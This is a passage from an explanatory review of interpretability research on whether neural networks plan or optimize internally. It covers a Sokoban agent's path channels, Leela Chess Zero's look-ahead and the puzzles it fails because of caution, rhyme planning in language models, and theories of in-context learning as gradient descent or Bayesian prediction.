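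To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to erase the short route and point the first arrow along the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of 200 levels, depending on which layer they edited. When the two routes were for a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 56% to 81% of levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

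This shows that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. For evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues relied on examples in which the arrows first ran along an impossible route and then switched to a longer one that worked. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for activations that recorded how good each plan was and found none. They also found that the number of idle steps a level needed didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

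### How the paths grow

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the same network's algorithm from its weights (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They didn't need probes, because individual channels hold the plan. They call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. For example, a "box right" channel is active on squares from which the network will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

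The network builds a plan as follows:

- **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
- **Extending.** Other weights spread this activation one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. They favor going straight over turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases its last few squares and lets another route emerge.
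- **Choosing.** When two routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions inhibit each other. The more active one suppresses the other.

In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target runs straight up to a wall, turns, and hits another wall. Negative activation then travels back to an earlier junction, where the path takes the other branch and meets the path coming from the box. After that, other channels pick out the planned direction at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

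Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with its parts.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step | solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Do the same to the other 37 channels | solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Do the same to 37 path channels picked at random | solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Make the negative activations at a wall positive | the planned path runs through the wall |
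| Cut the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels | two competing routes both stay active |
| Edit the box-movement channels to call for a different move | the agent complies in 86.3% of cases |
| Edit the channels that pass on the next move | the agent complies in about 99% of cases |

The ablations removed only the information stored in the channels, so the network could still start a new plan from the current board before each move. This is probably why it still solved some levels without its path memory. The table shows the wall experiment on a single level, but the researchers repeated it on cases from 512 levels where a path was shrinking. The edit stopped the pruning in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for channels that hold imminent ones. The researchers suggest that the rate is lower for imminent moves because negative activations in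 those channels also have other uses.

The network's algorithm explains a failure that its goal doesn't. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the two walls, its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares and never met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let the network solve the level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. These figures come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked. The description "it tries to get the boxes onto the targets" gives no reason to expect trouble on a large board and doesn't suggest how to fix it.

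### Is there an objective?

The Sokoban network has a generator, since experimenters can see routes that it represents and then drops. It also has a selector, the inhibition between directions. The evaluator is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path's activation acts as its score, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the more strongly activated path. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the first clear example of one that acts as an agent.

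If activation is the score, it differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step. The activations don't record how long a path is, and short paths usually win because they connect sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. A planner that compared lengths would have picked the shorter route both times.

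This result is a good argument for the mechanistic description. Someone who describes the network as minimizing steps will predict most of its routes correctly but get this one wrong. The researchers suspected that they could make the network take the longer route because they knew how the paths grow, and they then found a way to do it.

Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be. Routes compete square by square, and no single place in the network holds the value of a whole plan, which may be why the 2024 attempt to find one failed. It seems fair to call this a search, since the network produces alternatives and rejects some of them for good reasons. But the goal "connect each box to a target" is spread over the weights that start, extend and prune paths, so nobody could replace it by changing one stored quantity. An experimenter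 could probably send a box to a false target by editing the activations that mark targets, but that would only change where the target is, as with the cart's rule. A better test of whether the network has an editable objective would be to make it prefer, say, the route with the fewest turns.

The search also doesn't decide every move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box on difficult levels and found that the network followed the edit only 49% of the time. It tended not to follow edits that would obviously trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to another plan for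 no apparent reason. The researchers also don't know what determines when it leaves one box to work on another.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. To learn what the network does by itself, researchers switch off the search program and study the network's policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. The network alone has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to examine.

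Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one winning line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 in the starting position should affect its choice of first move.

Game-playing networks do search. Researchers made a small change to each chess position that affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's. They then patched Leela's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55, excluding the square where the winning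 move lands and the square the researchers had changed.

They also found that an attention head, L12H12, often copies information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. Zeroing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

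This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so the results apply to unusually complex positions. They don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works. They also followed only the winning line and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. If it doesn't, the network has look-ahead but no selector, and a set of rules that recognize promising sequences might produce the same results.

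*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The network holds some information about the fifth and even the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, though a probe is less accurate for later moves. The results vary greatly with the type of position. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

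Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. So the network can hold two candidate lines at once, and each supports its own first move. The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens one move automatically raises the others. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

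### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at ones it gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations at any layer into move probabilities as though the later layers had contributed nothing. This gives a separate chess player for every layer. In a tournament between these players, the one from the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268, so the last layer usually improves play a great deal.

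In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer finds the solution but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. After filtering much as Jenner and colleagues did, they had 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50%, given the correct moves before it. So the network can finish these winning lines once the first move has been played, but it doesn't choose that move itself. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

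In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution survives until the last step of the network's computation, a feed-forward layer. That is hard to explain by chance guesses scattered across the layers, even though a puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of many layers happens to hit on the solution.

The look-ahead also seems to work on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, the follow-up square was again unusually important, and zeroing the same connection in L12H12 again lowered the winning move's probability. In one mate in two, the probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching and zeroing also had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the winning move's lower initial probability.

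It is less clear how much look-ahead contributes to the solutions that the network drops. The researchers took forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they zeroed the connection, the winning move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, it stayed first, which could be due to other look-ahead components or to simpler heuristics.

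The network's other output, the value head, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So the value head evaluates these cases well, but the policy output doesn't apply it to the positions that its moves lead to, and the moves don't follow the scores, as with the CoinRun network.

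### Why the last layers change the move

Most of the forgotten solutions look dangerous, since 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice and about three quarters of the winning moves give check. In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, so they measured how much each layer favors moves that protect the player's own king, reduce the opponent's threats, create threats or expose the opponent's king. Early and middle layers favor attack, and later layers give more weight to safety.

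To test this, they pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network respond less to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

These results are good evidence that the network fails many puzzles because of its caution. They are weaker evidence that the push works by recovering answers the look-ahead had found. With the push, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Those percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier answer to recover. Attacking play tends to work in puzzles, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them anyway. Sandmann and colleagues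 also acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements its caution, and that they ran these causal tests on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela's policy learns to match the moves that the engine's search program explores most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The network would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. Avoiding risky moves is presumably sensible in ordinary games, but the network also does it in these positions, where it is a mistake.

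### What each description fails to predict

"It plays to win" is a good description of Leela's policy network most of the time. Anyone who relied on this description and could solve the puzzles would correctly predict the network's moves in 88.6% of the general set. In a forgotten puzzle, they would wrongly predict that the network plays the sacrifice.

A heuristic that marks down risky-looking moves, whatever they lead to, fits the network's behavior better than the description of it as trying to win, even if we add that it can't see very far or that it wants to win safely. Limited foresight could explain failures in long lines, but many of these puzzles are mates in two, and the network's activations contain the follow-up move. Wanting to win safely doesn't explain the missed mates, because nothing is safer than a forced checkmate, and a network that judged moves by their outcomes would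 play it. The skeptical view predicts this kind of heuristic, although here it exists alongside real look-ahead.

The description "it contains look-ahead" fails in the same positions. Someone who had read only the earlier studies and assumed that the network plays what it finds would also wrongly predict the sacrifice. The look-ahead is present and working, but it is not the only thing that contributes to the move.

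Knowing about both the look-ahead and the caution helps us predict the network's moves, but only to a limited extent. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. Combined with the steering results, this implies that the network loses about 10% of the solutions that involve a sacrifice and 3% of the others, leaving aside puzzles that no layer solves. So even when the winning move is a sacrifice, the best guess is still that the network will play it, though the caution is a reason to be less confident. To predict which sacrifices the network will reject, we would have to measure how strongly its last layers suppress each one.

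The answer also depends on whether we are describing the network or the whole engine. With search switched on and enough time, the engine finds the forgotten solutions, so "it plays to win" accurately describes the engine. The network's last layer slows this search in forgotten puzzles and speeds it up in solved ones.

In the Sokoban network, the plan has much more control over the next move. The channels that choose the move read it from the plan, and editing the plan usually changes it. The known exceptions are mostly pushes that would trap a box. This network, too, might reject good moves that look bad. To test this, an experimenter could build levels whose only solution starts with a push that looks like it would trap a box, and check whether the path channels contain that push when the agent doesn't make it.

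For chess, the most informative experiment would use positions from ordinary games, since puzzles are a poor guide to how often look-ahead matters. The experimenter would find the activations that represent a line the network rejects, edit them so that the line appears to end in checkmate, and see whether the network switches to it. The result would matter most in positions where look-ahead and the network's other preferences favor different moves. If the network nearly always switched, search would determine its moves, and we could expect it to pursue winning lines in unfamiliar positions. If it switched only when the line also looked safe, look-ahead would be one influence among several, and predictions based on it would fail wherever the other influences were stronger.

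## Do language models plan or optimize internally?

In chess and Sokoban, an experimenter knows from the rules which future moves to look for inside a network. A language model can write almost anything next, so its plans, if it has any, are harder to find. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read a plan written there. It is much less clear what happens in the activations while a model produces ordinary text. Researchers have tested whether a model chooses a word well before writing it and builds the sentence to fit. They have also tested whether a model given examples in its prompt learns from them by running an optimization algorithm as it reads.

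### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model's activations already contained components that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a word that didn't fit, such as "green", the model wrote that word instead of a rhyme.

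The result looks like planning because suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. "Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but makes no sense before "habit". However, the evidence is a few examples from one model, and Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base a definition of planning on this kind of evidence. Under their definition, a model plans if its activations represent a later word and that representation causes the model both to write the word at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning).

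Earlier studies often counted a model as planning if a probe could read a future word from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen think this is far too lenient. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting by twos takes no planning. Even a representation that causes the model to write a later word may not be a plan. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" probably plays no part in choosing that word.

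A model that meets both conditions looks ahead, since it computes a later word and uses it to choose the current one. But it may not search, because neither condition requires it to compare "rabbit" with "habit" and pick the better one. The chess network's look-ahead also didn't establish whether that network compares alternatives.

### "A" or "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" may require the shortest plan in English, because the choice depends on the next word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on this kind of choice.

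| Parameters | Cases that need "a" | Cases that need "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | always right | always wrong |
| 4 and 8 billion | over 80% right | improves steadily with size |
| 14 billion | over 80% right | over 80% right |

Smaller models fail even when they can work out what comes next. In a similar test, a model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

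To see how the models choose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce part of a layer's computation with interpretable features. Only a few features are active on any given input, and each should respond to a single concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. In cases where they had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five greatly improved their performance, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change made much difference when the correct article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the plan only when the default is wrong.

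A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planning features work largely through other features, such as ones for "say an". Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", which seems right, though the plan in these cases is still only a word or two long.

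The best description for predicting these models' behavior depends on their size. "It picks the article that fits the noun" describes the largest model well, but "it writes 'a'" is shorter and more accurate for the smallest two.

### Couplets without much preparation

A couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It seems to do this without much planning. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound and uses it to choose the last word.

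To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different sound. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, since they rhymed only about 60% of the time without the intervention.

Their test for backward planning was less successful. They took the second lines that the model had written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the words written under the change did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

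There were some exceptions in the larger models. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this while the models continued simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream", which is planning over a phrase rather than a line.

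Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives language models little reason to plan. The model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct words before it. Even if it would have written "a", it is given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output, where an early mistake can affect what follows, so it might learn to plan more. If so, results from models with little reinforcement learning could underestimate planning in newer models with much more.

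### Information that sits unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where a model stores the rhyme for a line it is about to write. If the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model could look back at "fright" when choosing a rhyming word, or it could copy the rhyme to the line break before starting the second line. They examined the open model families Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

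Probes suggested that, in the larger models of all three families, the word that would end the second line was easier to read at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, the difference in probe accuracy between these two positions grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest models clearly showed a difference. As a check, Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, these probes did no better than guessing from word frequency.

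Then they used activation patching, replacing activations with those from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with that word when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
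| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Copying one layer at a time changed the rhyme at most 63% of the time, at layer 33. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. At around layer 30, changes at the last word stop having much effect and changes at the line break start to matter. Five attention heads copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads copy changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing the output of random heads had no effect.

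Someone who had seen only the probe results might say that Llama-3.1-70B has chosen its rhyme by the line break, and would then wrongly predict that editing the line break changes the rhyme. "It will try to rhyme" is equally true of Llama and Gemma, but predicting where an edit will change the rhyme requires the mechanistic description. Ma and Rui counted only the rhyme at the end of the line, so their patching tests forward planning but doesn't show whether Gemma chooses earlier words in the line to prepare for the rhyme.

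### Do all models plan a little?

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method called steering. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

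This agrees with Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma2. It also shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, because a model with 9 billion parameters does and one with 70 billion doesn't.

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen. They took second lines that the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the last word and the first line. A model given only the remaining words completed them with the right rhyme sound more often than chance, without being told to rhyme. When the models had been steered toward a new rhyme, their lines led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, though more weakly than larger ones.

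Part of this effect could come from the topic rather than a plan. A first line that ends in "night" probably leads to a second line about darkness or the moon, and such a line often ends in "light" anyway. Steering doesn't fully rule this out, because the average over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" probably captures some of their shared meaning as well as their sound. Steering between rhymes while keeping the topic the same would help. On the other hand, Hanna and Ameisen's test may be too strict, because they were still steering the model toward the new rhyme when it finished the lines, which could hide a small advantage from better preparation.

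The two sets of results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice of continuation. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. In one couplet, steering changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain" but left the words before it unchanged. So the evidence from open models mostly supports planning the last few words of a line. Only the few examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that a model builds most of a line around its rhyme.

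A user could look for evidence of planning in the mistakes a model makes when few words rhyme with the first line. A model that plans the whole next line should still end it naturally, while one that looks for a rhyme only at the last word should more often miss the rhyme or force in a word that makes no sense.

### How far ahead a transformer could look

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that on one type of problem a transformer with ten layers could look much more than ten steps ahead, even though it runs through its layers only once for each token.

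The model must find a route through a network of one-way streets. The prompt lists the streets, the starting point and the destination, and the model writes down each junction it visits. It uses depth-first search, moving to unvisited junctions and backing up when it reaches a dead end. A model with one layer can do this only if its size grows with the square of the number of junctions, at least when there are many streets. With two layers, its size needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of junctions.

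Additional layers allow the model to look ahead before each move. For any k of at least 3, there are weights with which a k-layer transformer can check whether one of the next junctions leads to the destination, up to a total distance of

1 + 2^(k−3)

streets. That is 2 streets with three layers, 5 with five layers and 129 with ten. The distance grows so quickly because every layer after the second, except the last, doubles how far the model can see from each of the next junctions. If each junction has a list of all the places within four streets, it can combine the lists of those places to get everything within eight.

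This shows that such weights exist, but not whether training would find them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can produce the search covers only the two-layer model, with its first layer fixed in advance and its training data specially arranged. That model searches in the text it writes, with no extra look-ahead. The deeper construction also lets every position in the prompt read every other, whereas each position in a typical language model can read only what came before. The construction checks only whether the destination is within range, not which route is best.

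Depth therefore doesn't rule out looking many steps ahead within a single pass, but it gives little reason to expect trained models to do this. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, yet the experiments found no sign that it uses a rhyme stored at the line break.

### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A language model often does better on a new case of a task when the prompt includes a few examples, although its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that the model quite literally contains an optimizer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, could perform a step of gradient descent on the examples.

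Their task is linear regression. Each of N examples pairs an input x_i with an answer y_i, and the aim is to find a matrix W such that Wx_i is close to y_i. The usual loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²,

and one step of gradient descent from a starting matrix W₀, with step size η, changes the matrix by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ.

Now suppose each token contains one example, e_i = (x_i, y_i). An attention layer without the usual softmax function updates every token by

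e_j ← e_j + P Σ (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)ᵀ(W_Q e_j),

where P, W_V, W_K and W_Q are weight matrices set during training. Choose W_K and W_Q so that they keep x and discard y. The product of the last two factors is then x_iᵀx_j, which measures how similar the two inputs are. Choose W_V so that it turns each example into its error, W₀x_i − y_i, and let P multiply everything by η/N. The x part of each token stays the same, and the y part becomes

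y_j + (η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i) x_iᵀx_j = y_j − ΔW x_j.

For the new case, the y part starts at −W₀x and ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives exactly the updated matrix's answer. The layer produces the result of a gradient step without changing any of its own weights.

For example, let W be a single number that starts at 0, and let η be 0.4. The examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) both fit y = 3x. One step gives W = 0.2 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 3, so the prediction for x = 4 is 12, which is correct. With the examples (2, 6) and (4, 12), which lie on the same line, one step gives W = 0.2 × (6×2 + 12×4) = 12. The prediction for x = 4 is then 48 instead of 12, because the step size that worked for the smaller inputs is too large for these.

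### Evidence from trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems, without specifying a method for solving them. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. When inputs were larger than in training, the layer's error grew just as it did for gradient descent. This last test is the most informative for prediction, because describing the layer as learning the line from the examples gives no reason to expect that error.

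Networks with several layers did better than as many ordinary gradient steps as they had layers. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps, making the regression problem easier to solve. When they put the softmax function back, the match was still good but less close.

These networks had trained on exactly the kind of task used to test them. In the follow-up *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences, which is closer to how language models learn. The early layers learned to combine neighboring items into pairs, and later layers used these pairs as training examples. Over the course of a sequence, the predictions of a standard transformer with seven attention layers improved almost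 exactly as those from seven steps of the researchers' own optimizer did. The researchers had tuned that optimizer to predict the sequences well, rather than to imitate the transformer.

The follow-up also explains a strange mistake. When the researchers gave these models a regression task as a sequence of alternating inputs and answers, the error rose for a while as they added examples, then fell. Other researchers had seen the same pattern in large language models. The error rises in these models because they pair every item with the next one, so they also treat each answer as if it predicted the following input. With n examples, that adds n − 1 false pairs. The rise would surprise someone who thought the model was trying to learn the regression task, but not someone who knew its internal objective was to predict every item from the one before. An ordinary least-squares program with the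 same objective makes the same mistake.

Both papers describe these networks as mesa-optimizers, or learned optimizers. The description fits best when several layers improve an answer step by step. A single step from zero is only a weighted sum of the example answers, and Sourbut's objection about the formula for a best-fitting line applies to it. Unlike the Sokoban network, these networks have the internal objective of fitting the numbers in the prompt, so their objective changes with every prompt. Finding such an optimizer in a language model would help explain how the model learns from examples, but wouldn't show that the model is pursuing any outcome in the world.

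### When training finds gradient descent, and when it doesn't

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) study a one-layer model without softmax, trained on sequences in which multiplying each vector by a fixed matrix gives the next one. They prove that the trained model performs exactly one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence satisfies a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if that vector's coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and finite moments.

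Even then, the resulting optimizer can work poorly. If the first vectors come from a standard normal distribution, the trained model takes its gradient step but still doesn't predict the next vector correctly. Zheng and colleagues prove that without the condition, training generally doesn't produce ordinary gradient descent. The result depends on specific conditions even for a single simplified layer, so we can't assume it holds for a full language model trained on human text.

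Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked at an ordinary model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query matrices (W_K and W_Q) whose entries are more than 99.99% zeros, and that LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. In this form the argument is weak.

Von Oswald and colleagues note that only the product of the two matrices has to match, and many pairs of matrices with hardly any zeros have the same product.

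Their argument from order is stronger. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten orders, and its output probabilities changed with the order. This rules out the claim that the model's in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the whole set of examples. It doesn't rule out every algorithm built from gradient steps. A model that reads from left to right processes each example without access to later ones, so a series of gradient steps inside it could also depend on the order.

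Shen and colleagues also trained the model further on the same examples, adjusting either all or some of its weights. This changed its output probabilities differently than putting the examples in the prompt did, which is good evidence against the idea that a prompt works like a short round of extra training. It is less relevant to von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which gradient descent adjusts a small model represented in the activations and leaves LLaMa's weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

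### Predicting without looking inside

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts what a model learns from its prompt. The prediction doesn't use the model's weights. It assumes instead that the model makes nearly the best predictions possible given its training data, with a bias toward simple strategies. This is an optimization description in Dennett's sense, because it predicts the model's output from what the model ought to conclude.

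They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks, D, and compared them with two ideal predictors that use Bayes' rule. The memorizing predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the D training tasks and infers which one. The generalizing predictor assumes that the prompt could come from any task of the same general kind.

One of their tasks is to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose a model has trained on only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. It now sees 100 balls from a new urn, 50 of them red. The memorizing predictor is almost certain that this is the 20% urn, because the 90% urn would fit even worse, so it gives a 20% chance that the next ball is red. The generalizing predictor adds one imaginary ball of each color to the count and gives red a chance of 51/102, or 50%.

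Wurgaft and colleagues predict that a real model's output is a weighted average of the two:

prediction = p × memorizing + (1 − p) × generalizing.

The weight p depends on how well each strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but it becomes more complex as D grows. The advantage in fit counts for more as training goes on, while the complexity stays the same. With a moderate number of tasks, a model should therefore generalize at first and later switch to memorizing.

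The transformers did this on all three types of task the researchers tried: urns, linear regression and classification. With only three adjustable numbers, the formula predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used to set those numbers. It also predicted that the time before a model switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the experimental results matched.

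### What each account predicts

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts are partly compatible. For linear regression, the generalizing predictor is a form of least squares, and gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer with enough steps. The Bayesian account gives the answer a good learner should reach, and the gradient descent account describes how a network might get there and how close it gets with a given number of layers. Their predictions differ when something prevents the network from reaching the ideal answer, or when the training tasks are few enough to memorize.

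| Change | Gradient descent account | Bayesian account |
|---|---|---|
| Add layers | predictions improve as with more steps | no specific prediction |
| Use larger inputs than in training | a fixed step size overshoots | no overshoot |
| Train on few tasks, then test on a new one | learns the new task | answers as if it were a familiar task |
| Train for much longer on a moderate number of tasks | no specific prediction | stops learning new tasks from the prompt |
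| Reorder the examples | no change | no change |

Von Oswald and colleagues' results support the gradient descent account in the first two rows. Their main regression experiments couldn't test the next two rows, because the networks never saw the same task twice and so had nothing to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues' results support the Bayesian account in those two rows. In the simple number example, the ideal predictor would correctly answer 12 for both pairs of examples, so anyone who used it to predict the one-layer network would miss the network's answer of 48.

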